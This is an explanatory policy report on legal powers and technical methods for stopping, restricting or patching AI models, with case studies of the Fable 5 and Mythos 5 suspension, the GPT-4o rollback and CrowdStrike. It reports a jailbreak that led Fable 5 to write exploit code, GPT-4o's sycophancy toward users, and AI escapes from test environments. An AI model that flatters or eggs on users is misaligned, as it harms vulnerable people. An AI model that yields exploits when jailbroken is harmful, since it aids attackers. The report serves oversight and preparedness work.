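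British ministers would probably have to rely on general emergency law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing laws might be too slow or too weak. These regulations could bind both developers and deployers, but they lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if it does not approve them. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, preferring public health law and a new Act, so a plan should not assume they would use them for AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, included a power to direct regulated organisations, such as large data centres, on national security grounds.

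Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally repair the damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's 2025 guide for generative AI services applies these phases to ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The non-binding guide asks service providers to prepare, monitor continuously, act quickly and then review what they did. The researchers suggest that the response and rescue phase should include suspending access to critically dangerous models.

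Chinese regulators have already given orders directly to deployers. After many technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues report that the regulators cited data security, and that China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and important production data. Because OpenClaw is open source, there was no central service to switch off, so the regulators told the organisations under their authority to limit its use. This is easier where the state owns many large companies, but any government could do the same for its own departments and public hospitals.

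| Power | Status in late November 2026 | Who decides | When an order ends | Could it bind a hospital that runs its own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed end | No, the hospital receives notice at most |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill, after a senator blocked the shortcut | The developer | When the developer chooses | No |
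| California proposal | Recommendation | State officials | When the imminent danger has passed | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | European Commission | No fixed end | Only through a recall by the provider |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | In force, with many high-risk rules postponed | National authorities | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | In force, for any serious emergency | Ministers | After 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations | Yes, if the regulations cover it |
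| Chinese guide for generative AI | Guidance | The service provider | When the provider chooses | No |

### Acting on early evidence

Officials cannot order an intervention until they know about an incident, so reporting deadlines limit how early they can act. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The developer and the agency would each name a contact and keep a phone line or mailbox staffed day and night. The first report would need only a short account of what happened, its effects and the company's response so far.

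| Rule | Status | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days |
| California Senate Bill 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California proposal | Recommendation | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
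| Ortega's proposal | Research proposal | 24 hours |
| US rules for nuclear plants | In force | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |

California's law, as published by Counsel Stack, allows the 24-hour report to go to any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency. A short deadline helps only if the law covers the right events. CalMatters notes that few incidents count under the law unless they involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, and that campaigners want it to include cases like the recent escapes from test environments.

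Ortega deals with this by defining incidents in terms of claims the developer has already made. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a threat to national security. Any later event that weakened one of its claims would be an incident. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. If it then found someone using the model to learn how to attack an electrical substation, it would have to report this within a day, even if no power had been lost.

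Other dangerous industries already report events that hurt nobody. In 2024 the operator of an American nuclear plant notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must report the escape of certain organisms even if nobody falls ill. Ortega argues that AI companies need a similarly clear test. Staff on a night shift might argue over a vaguer one, such as whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, while the incident continued.

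The scheme gives developers an incentive to claim as little as possible, because only claims they have made can later weaken. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves open how the scheme would apply to open-weight models.

After an incident was reported, the agency would coordinate containment if needed. Ortega's examples mostly deal with the effects of an attack, such as restoring an electricity grid or speeding up vaccine production. These measures would complement a shutdown order. He points out that a government with clear authority can act fast. US aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. Pennsylvania's governor took about 56 hours to announce a partial evacuation around Three Mile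 Island after the reactor accident in 1979.

The strength of evidence needed should depend on the cost of the measure. If p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that acting now would prevent and C is the cost of the measure, acting is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Suppose that waiting a week for proof would allow $1 billion of harm if the danger is real, and that either a restriction or a shutdown would prevent all of it. If the restriction would cost deployers $2 million, it is worth ordering when the chance of real danger exceeds 0.2%. A shutdown that would cost them $50 million is worth ordering only above 5%. A warning that experts rate at 2% would therefore justify restricting the system that night but not shutting it down. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, and an official who wants to act can always assume a larger harm. The calculation is still a good reason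 to permit mild measures on weaker evidence than severe ones, rather than set a single trigger of 10 deaths for both.

### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute's article is mainly about governors, but its argument applies to any official who can stop a model. It warns that fear of AI could lead officials to claim sweeping powers before an emergency exists, or to keep them after it ends, though it does not oppose emergency action itself. The article cites a poll in which 17% of Americans considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Amid such fear, an official might face little resistance to a broad order.

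Experience with COVID-19 supports the warning. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also set limits, but only after governors had used the powers and the debate had become partisan.

Cato wants objective findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved, before an official can declare an AI emergency. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. A declaration would lapse quickly, perhaps after 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each later renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also list the emergency tools that apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones, such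 as commandeering property.

An independent finding takes time, and a developer's internal warning may be the only evidence on the first night. This conflicts less with Ortega's proposal than it seems to, because an unconfirmed warning can justify requiring a report without justifying a long shutdown. Cato also accepts that a governor must be able to respond in the first hours. A law could therefore let officials act on credible evidence at first and require stronger proof the longer an order lasts. The periods below are only an example.

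| Time since the order | Evidence needed | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Credible evidence of imminent serious harm, including a warning from the developer | The head of the responsible agency |
| Day 4 to day 14 | Confirmation by a technical body independent of the company | The agency and that body |
| After day 14 | New evidence at each renewal | The legislature |

Time limits on emergency orders suit AI less well than floods, because a flood goes down on its own but a faulty model remains dangerous until someone repairs it. The Fable 5 classifier took about two weeks, and a harder repair could easily take longer. If the legislature was on holiday or could not agree to extend the order, the order would lapse and the company could switch the faulty model back on. The law could avoid this by letting the agency keep a narrow restriction on the faulty ability after a full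 shutdown order lapsed, subject to court review.

Deployers also need a way to make their case to the agency. H.R. 9917 gives the right of appeal to the company that receives the order, and the published accounts of California's proposal mention only developers. A hospital with no safe fallback could not formally ask for even six more hours to switch its wards to paper. The agency could grant named critical deployers a short exemption by phone, which would let officials stop a model for everyone else without waiting for the slowest hospital.

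## Changing or stopping a hosted model

Whoever runs a hosted model can change or stop it without waiting for deployers. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two models worldwide the same evening it received a government order. Anthropic then waited more than two weeks for permission to switch both back on.

### How a change reaches every user

A request to a hosted model usually passes through similar stages at different companies. When the hospital's tool sends a patient's record, a gateway checks the account key. A router then uses the name of the requested model to pick servers that run it. A safety classifier may check the record before it reaches the model. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request. If the model outputs a request to search the web or run code, separate software carries it out. A classifier may also check the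 answer before the hospital receives it.

Staff can intervene at any of these stages. At the gateway, they can refuse every request for a model, or every request from accounts outside an allowlist, and the deployer's software receives an error. This is usually the quickest measure because it needs no training or spare machines. At the router, they can send requests for a faulty version to another version, provided that enough servers run it to carry the load. They can also install an updated classifier, or rewrite the system prompt within minutes. To turn off web browsing or code execution for everyone, they can use a feature switch, which is a stored setting that the software checks before it uses a tool.

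Deployers notice an error at once, but they may not notice when the host reroutes their requests to another version of the model. A hospital that tested one version's summaries could receive another version's for days. Many services return the model's name with each answer, but this helps only if the deployer's software records the name and alerts someone when it changes.

### Fixed versions, cloud copies and agents

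Customers can often request a model either by its exact version or by an alias, such as "latest", which the developer can point to any version. A medical software vendor may build its product on an exact version because it has tested that version's summaries. If that version turns out to be faulty, pointing the alias to an older model won't affect the vendor's product. The developer must either block the faulty version, which stops the product, or substitute a model that the vendor never tested. The contract could specify in advance which to do, and the deployer register could record the choice. Blocking is probably right for a tool that suggests drug doses, while substitution is probably right for a tool that shortens a newsletter.

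Aliases have the opposite drawback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the June order might matter most to companies whose systems automatically adopt the newest model. Such a company could have depended on Fable 5 within three days of its release without anyone there choosing it. The firm advised customers to search their model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for remaining references to the suspended models.

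A copy of a model hosted by a cloud provider may lack the developer's newest classifier until the provider installs it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told customers to check whether a vendor could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervened.

Agents are harder to stop cleanly because they work for hours and call the model hundreds of times. Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar. If the developer cuts off the model after the agent has deleted the old bookings but before it has made the new ones, the cutoff itself leaves the clinic with missing bookings. Blocking the model also doesn't stop programs the agent has already started or cancel passwords it holds. If the fault is mild, the developer can refuse new tasks and let current ones reach a safe stopping point. If the agent is doing the harm, the developer should block its next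 call immediately, while the deployer cancels its passwords and stops its programs.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Greenberg Traurig called the order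 the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An account key identifies the paying customer but not the person typing. A software vendor might use one key for requests from thousands of doctors, whose nationalities even the vendor may not know. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running. Any order that depends on a fact the developer does not know is likely to have the same result, whether the fact is nationality, profession or the purpose of a request.

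Status notices show roughly how the news spread. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves one in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) covers Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests to AI models. IsDown's times appear to be in UTC.

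| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 13 June, 01:26 | AWS posts its notice | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify reports that requests for Fable 5 are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 14 days |
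| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services | 19 days |

These are the times of the notices, so the cut-off itself may have come earlier. A Netlify customer who relied on Netlify for news would still have waited about seven and a half hours longer than one who watched Anthropic's page. Netlify also marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere. According to Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, Anthropic's own entry stayed open for 19 days, while its incidents typically last five hours. An intermediary's status page is therefore a poor way to learn whether a model is back. Sending a small test request every few minutes would be more reliable.

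Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to it. This order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could approve a short list of organisations by name but could not do so for the public. Fable 5 returned on 1 July to Anthropic's own website, coding tools and direct customers worldwide. Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud "as quickly as possible", which gave customers there no date to plan around.

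### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The administration cited national security. According to Bove, it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic later said the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

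Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. The letter gave no details of the concern, and officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, the request to fix some code, and only verbally. The flaws Anthropic saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

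Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A jailbreak like this would score near the bottom of the severity scales for capability gain. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about the results. But the government has published nothing that contradicts them, and Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

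Officials still had a reasonable case for acting on the first night. The model was three days old, its developer described the underlying abilities as greater than those of almost any human expert, and nobody could establish in a few hours that the jailbreak was narrow. The case for the following 17 days is much weaker, because by then the tests were available. The order also fitted the danger badly. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so a ban on foreign nationals was too narrow for a serious danger and too broad for a slight one. The order may also have slowed the repair by barring some of Anthropic's engineers from the model.

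Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* noted that the order came ten days after the executive order that set up voluntary government testing before release. That scheme contained no procedure for withdrawing a model already on sale. The analyst firm Constellation Research concluded in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers can launch models and lose them with almost no notice, and advised businesses to consider open models they can own or to avoid the newest models. Owning a copy protects a business from a sudden withdrawal, but its own staff would then have to install any emergency patch.

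### Why the return took longer than the cut-off

Anthropic could cut off the models by itself, but it could not restore them until the government agreed. During the 18 days in between, it reviewed the Amazon report with officials and with Amazon, trained a new classifier, and let CAISI test the old and new safeguards. It has not published how much of that time went to technical work and how much to negotiation. A faster technical switch would have saved at most a few hours.

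Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but does not say how many more harmless coding requests it blocks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, someone who sends the Amazon prompt today may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, and the classifier did more to settle the dispute than to reduce the danger.

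A plan should therefore estimate separately how long it takes to stop a model and how long it takes to agree on its return. Deployers mostly need the second estimate. A hospital that has prepared for four hours without its tool may manage badly for 18 days, even though other Claude models stayed available. Officials and developers could shorten the wait by agreeing before any incident on who tests a repair, which attacks it must block, how many harmless requests it may block, and how soon the tester must answer. In June the two sides had to work out these terms while customers waited.

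### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had nobody to negotiate with when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

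- OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.
- Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm.
- On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI needed a day even on its own servers because the service had about 500 million users and the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Refusing requests, as Anthropic did, is simpler than answering all of them with a different model. The prompt change was a sensible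 first measure because staff could make it the same night and it left the service running.

OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to correct it, although it had tried the update on a small group of users before release. Those users seemed to like the update, but the trial counted signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and people often approve of flattery. An extra training signal based on the same kind of feedback had probably helped to cause the fault, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and launched the update because its measurements were positive. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

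### The CrowdStrike outage

An emergency measure can itself do serious harm, as the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new attack methods, much as an AI developer might send new rules to a filter. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent a file that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines. Many of them ran critical services.

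The software crashed because the file's format allowed for 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, which made the software try to read memory beyond the end of its list. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's tests had also accepted any value for the 21st input. An automatic checker passed the file because it was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be there.

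CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The small files bypassed these precautions. The company treated them as configuration data instead of code and sent them to everyone at once because new attacks spread quickly. AI developers may be tempted to make the same distinction. They might spend weeks testing new weights but send out a rewritten system prompt or an updated filter within the hour, although either could stop a hospital's tool from working.

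CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had crashed could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected one. These machines often needed repair by hand, and some encrypted ones also needed a recovery key. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of Windows machines running its software were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Meanwhile, criminals offered fake repair manuals and installers that contained malicious software.

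Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals by checking whether their internet services responded. They detected disruption at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including access to records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. These figures are a rough guide to harm, because the researchers could see only internet-facing systems and could not tell whether staff had found ways around the failure.

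A faulty filter on a hosted model should be easier to undo because the developer can remove it from its own servers, without hospitals having to repair their machines. Deployers could still lose hours of service, and agents could stop halfway through their tasks.

CrowdStrike now tests every such file within the software that will read it, and checks that the software never reads past the end of its list. It sends each file to a small "canary" group first and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each step to watch for crashes and false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. This protects them from bad updates, but customers who choose to wait will also receive urgent updates late. An AI developer that offers the same choice should reserve the right in its contract to override it for the most severe incidents.

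### Speed or a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a developer sends a change to a small share of systems first and to the rest only if it works there. The original fault continues to do harm during this trial. Whether to wait depends on how likely the change is to be faulty, how likely a trial is to reveal the problem, and how much damage a bad change would do.

Suppose that a patch has a 2% chance of being faulty, that a one-hour trial would catch 90% of faults, and that a faulty patch would cause $50 million in damage if it spread to everyone. Releasing it at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. With a trial, only a tenth of that risk remains, or $100,000, but the incident continues for another hour at a cost of c. The trial is the cheaper choice when

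c + $0.1 million < $1 million

so it pays only while the incident costs less than $0.9 million an hour. If the incident costs $200,000 an hour, the trial saves $700,000 on average. If it costs $3 million an hour, the trial wastes $2.1 million, and the developer should release the patch immediately.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The incident does harm at a steady rate, and a working patch ends the harm at once.
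- The trial group is so small that a faulty patch does negligible damage there.
- A fault that the trial misses causes the full $50 million in damage.
- Finding and repairing a fault takes equally long whether or not there was a trial.
- The developer cares about average cost and counts harm to the public as well as its own losses.

The size of the trial group does not by itself change the $0.9 million limit. If 10% of customers receive the patch first, a fault caught there does 10% of the damage it would do if everyone had the patch, but a working patch also protects 10% of customers during the hour. Both sides of the comparison therefore shrink by a tenth. A larger group is useful mainly if it makes the trial more likely to reveal a fault.

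The limit equals the chance of a fault times the chance of catching it times the damage, so it changes in proportion to each. The table varies one number at a time.

| Case | Chance of a fault | Chance of catching it | Damage if it spreads | Wait if the incident costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 90% | $50 million | $0.9 million an hour |
| Patch written in a hurry | 10% | 90% | $50 million | $4.5 million an hour |
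| Fault that users do not notice | 2% | 10% | $50 million | $0.1 million an hour |
| Patch for a model that many critical services use | 2% | 90% | $500 million | $9 million an hour |

A 90% chance of catching the fault is plausible for a fault like the one in the CrowdStrike file, which crashed machines so visibly that the company withdrew it in little over an hour. That figure is far too high for sycophancy, which OpenAI's trial missed. A developer that expects a subtle fault would do better to improve the test than to lengthen it. In the original example, a second hour that raised the chance of detection from 90% to 95% would be worth only 0.02 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50,000.

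The developer can often avoid the choice by sending a restriction first. Suppose switching off one tool cuts the cost of the $3 million-an-hour incident to $0.5 million an hour, including the cost to customers who need the tool. An hour's trial then has an expected cost of $0.5 million plus the $0.1 million risk that remains after the trial, which is less than the $1 million risk of releasing the patch untested. The restriction also has to reach everyone at once, so it should be a switch that staff have used in drills and know to be safe.

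Hospitals and other critical deployers should not be in the trial group, because that is where a bad patch could do the most harm. They would then keep the faulty model longest, so they most need the restriction while they wait for the patch.

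## Getting deployers who run their own copies to act

A patch for a self-hosted model does nothing until the deployer or its vendor installs it, and owners of ordinary software often install patches late or never. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, fixed two serious flaws called PHP2Shell. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 live websites that did not yet show a fixed version the next day. On five networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6% of these sites showed the fix two days after its release. On four cloud providers' networks, where site owners install updates themselves, 12.5% showed it after two days and 22.7% after two weeks.

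These are minimum figures because some systems install a fix without changing the version number, but IPinfo found that such fixes could not explain most of the gap. Self-hosted models resemble the cloud servers, so their developers should expect similar delays unless a vendor maintains the copies.

### From a published fix to a protected system

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example runs its own copy of the summary model, and the developer publishes a patch on a Friday evening. The hospital then has six steps to complete:

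1. Someone on duty receives the notice.
2. That person decides whether the notice is genuine.
3. A technician checks whether the hospital's copy is one of the affected versions.
4. The technician tests the patch on a spare machine, using old records with known allergies.
5. The technician installs it on every machine that runs the model, including backups.
6. The hospital tells the vendor or developer that it has finished, or what prevented it.

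If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, 59% of deployers (0.9⁵) end up protected, and the developer hears from only 53%. Improving one step from 90% to 99% raises the protected share to just 65%. A drill is useful because it can reveal a step that fails far more often than the others.

Testing is the step people are most tempted to skip. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This suits a company with its own test machines, but a small hospital can't judge a patch that is still under review, and a faulty one can do as much damage as the CrowdStrike file did. The hospital would do better to switch off the affected feature until a vendor has tested the patch.

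### What a good notice contains

The person who opens the notice may be a technician who has never heard of the developer. The table uses the allergy fault as an example to show what that person would need to know.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected copies | Version 4.2, with the hash of its weights, and any copy trained further from it |
| The fault | Summaries may leave out allergies |
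| What to do now | Switch off summaries and read the full record |
| Lasting remedy | A patch, with its size, its hash and the time it takes to install |
| How to check the result | Summarise the three sample records supplied; each summary must mention penicillin |
| Deadline | Noon on Sunday, because planned surgery resumes on Monday |
| Help | A telephone number that engineers answer day and night |
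| Who may see the notice | The named contact and colleagues who must act on it |
| Reply | "Patched", "switched off" or "unable to act", with the number of copies |

Security teams already have labels for who may see a warning. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes one such set, the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits a warning to named recipients, amber to an organisation and its clients on a need-to-know basis, and green to a trusted community, while clear lets anyone see it. The labels have no legal force, and even agreed secrecy can fail. Details of PHP2Shell appeared on a public forum a day early, despite an agreement to keep them private. A developer should therefore write even a red notice assuming it will leak, and leave out the wording of any jailbreak.

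### Preventing forged notices

An attacker could spread malicious software by sending hospitals a fake emergency notice that tells them to install something immediately. The usual defence is a digital signature. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret, and gives the public one to each deployer when they sign the contract. To sign a notice, the developer computes a hash of the text and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The hospital's software then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if a forger has changed even one word or used a different key.

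A criminal could still resend a genuine notice months later, such as one telling hospitals to return to a version that has since proved dangerous. To prevent this, the developer can include a serial number and an expiry date in the signed text. It should also sign the patch file so that deployers can detect if someone has swapped the download a genuine notice refers to. A government that may order shutdowns needs a published key too, since most deployers have never received such an order and would have no other quick way to check it.

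Keys can also leak. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) lists eight compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates. A forger with the developer's secret key could produce notices that pass every check. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring two employees to sign with separate keys. The hospital can check a notice by phoning the number in its contract rather than any number in the message. Neither precaution helps if an attacker gets into the developer's systems and alters the patch before anyone signs it. Help Net Security also reports that a password-stealing program got into two official releases of Microsoft's software for building agents.

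### What makes owners act

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. The 100 most popular websites all patched it within 48 hours. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable two days after disclosure and 3.1% about eight weeks later, with little progress after the first two weeks.

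Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, also tested whether warning operators directly would help. They split the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable hosts into two groups, warned one group first, and compared patching before warning the second. Operators in the first group had patched 39.5% of their hosts, compared with 26.8% in the second. The warning raised patching by almost half, but about 60% of the hosts in the first group were still vulnerable.

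Owners also had to replace any keys that attackers might have stolen. Only about 10% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those reused the old key. An AI notice could fail in the same way. If a faulty agent has exposed a bank's passwords, the bank must change them as well as patch the agent, so the notice should list the two tasks separately.

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) studied how the sender and wording of a notice affect the response. The researchers found 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics without a required privacy setting. Most owners received a letter or an email from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group. Each message described the problem as a threat to privacy, a breach of the law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. Overall, 56.6% of the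 notified owners fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of those who received nothing. The rate was 33.9% for emails from the computer science group about privacy and 76.3% for letters from the law group about legal compliance.

These rates are probably too high for an AI patch, because the setting was easy to change and owners had little reason to refuse. By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines, which may have raised the highest figure. The experiment also lasted two months, and letters are too slow for an incident on a Friday night. A developer could still use the legal wording by opening a phone call or email with the contract clause that requires the deployer to act. Developers also need good contact details. The researchers looked up addresses by hand because more than half the emails had bounced in some earlier studies. In the follow-up survey, 19.5% of owners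 did not know that their site used Google Analytics.

Describing the attack in a notice may not persuade more people to act. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), 45.3% of website owners fixed all the problems on their site when their message included an attack scenario, compared with 52.0% when it did not. One type of fault accounted for most of the difference, so the effect may not hold elsewhere. But a developer that prefers to keep a jailbreak secret can probably leave it out of the notice with little effect on how many deployers act.

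National response teams can pass warnings to system owners whom a developer cannot identify. For *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), researchers contacted 168 such teams about a fault in the system that directs internet users to websites. After three campaigns, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains but only 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that answer queries about domains. About 2% of the teams replied that it was outside their mandate. Before an incident, a developer could ask each team whether it would forward a warning about an AI model.

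Some owners don't act because they don't know they have the faulty part. The Log4Shell flaw was in a logging component often buried inside other software. Google found more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the faulty code, mostly through another package. A government review board reported in 2022 that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) recalls that CISA, companies and others worked for several months to find and repair the affected products. A hospital whose vendor has built a model into a product faces the same search, unless the deployer register already lists the model.

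A deadline after which something stops working can prompt action faster than a warning. In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certain website certificates on the 27th. IPinfo checked 643 university web addresses and found that 88% relied on those certificates on 21 October and 9% a week later. Attacks also prompted quick action, though not always repairs. After someone tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets, owners disconnected their refrigeration control pages from the internet, and the number still reachable fell from 1,324 to 131 in about a month. For an AI model, disconnecting may be the right first response if the deployer has a fallback ready.

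### Binding deadlines

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Since late 2021 it has also set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix them. The deadline for new flaws was at first usually two weeks. In 2023 CISA reported that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. Listed flaws are more dangerous and better known, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

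Progress is slower where the list is only advice. According to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, quoted by CyberScoop (2026), organisations in general fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that updates its 2019 and 2021 rules and gives agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, the deadline depends on whether the public internet can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they would gain. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in.

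A three-day deadline is practical only because the directive lets agencies postpone other work. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In the PHP2Shell case, CISA listed the flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). That deadline came eight days after the fix was released and 12 days after the first recorded attack attempt.

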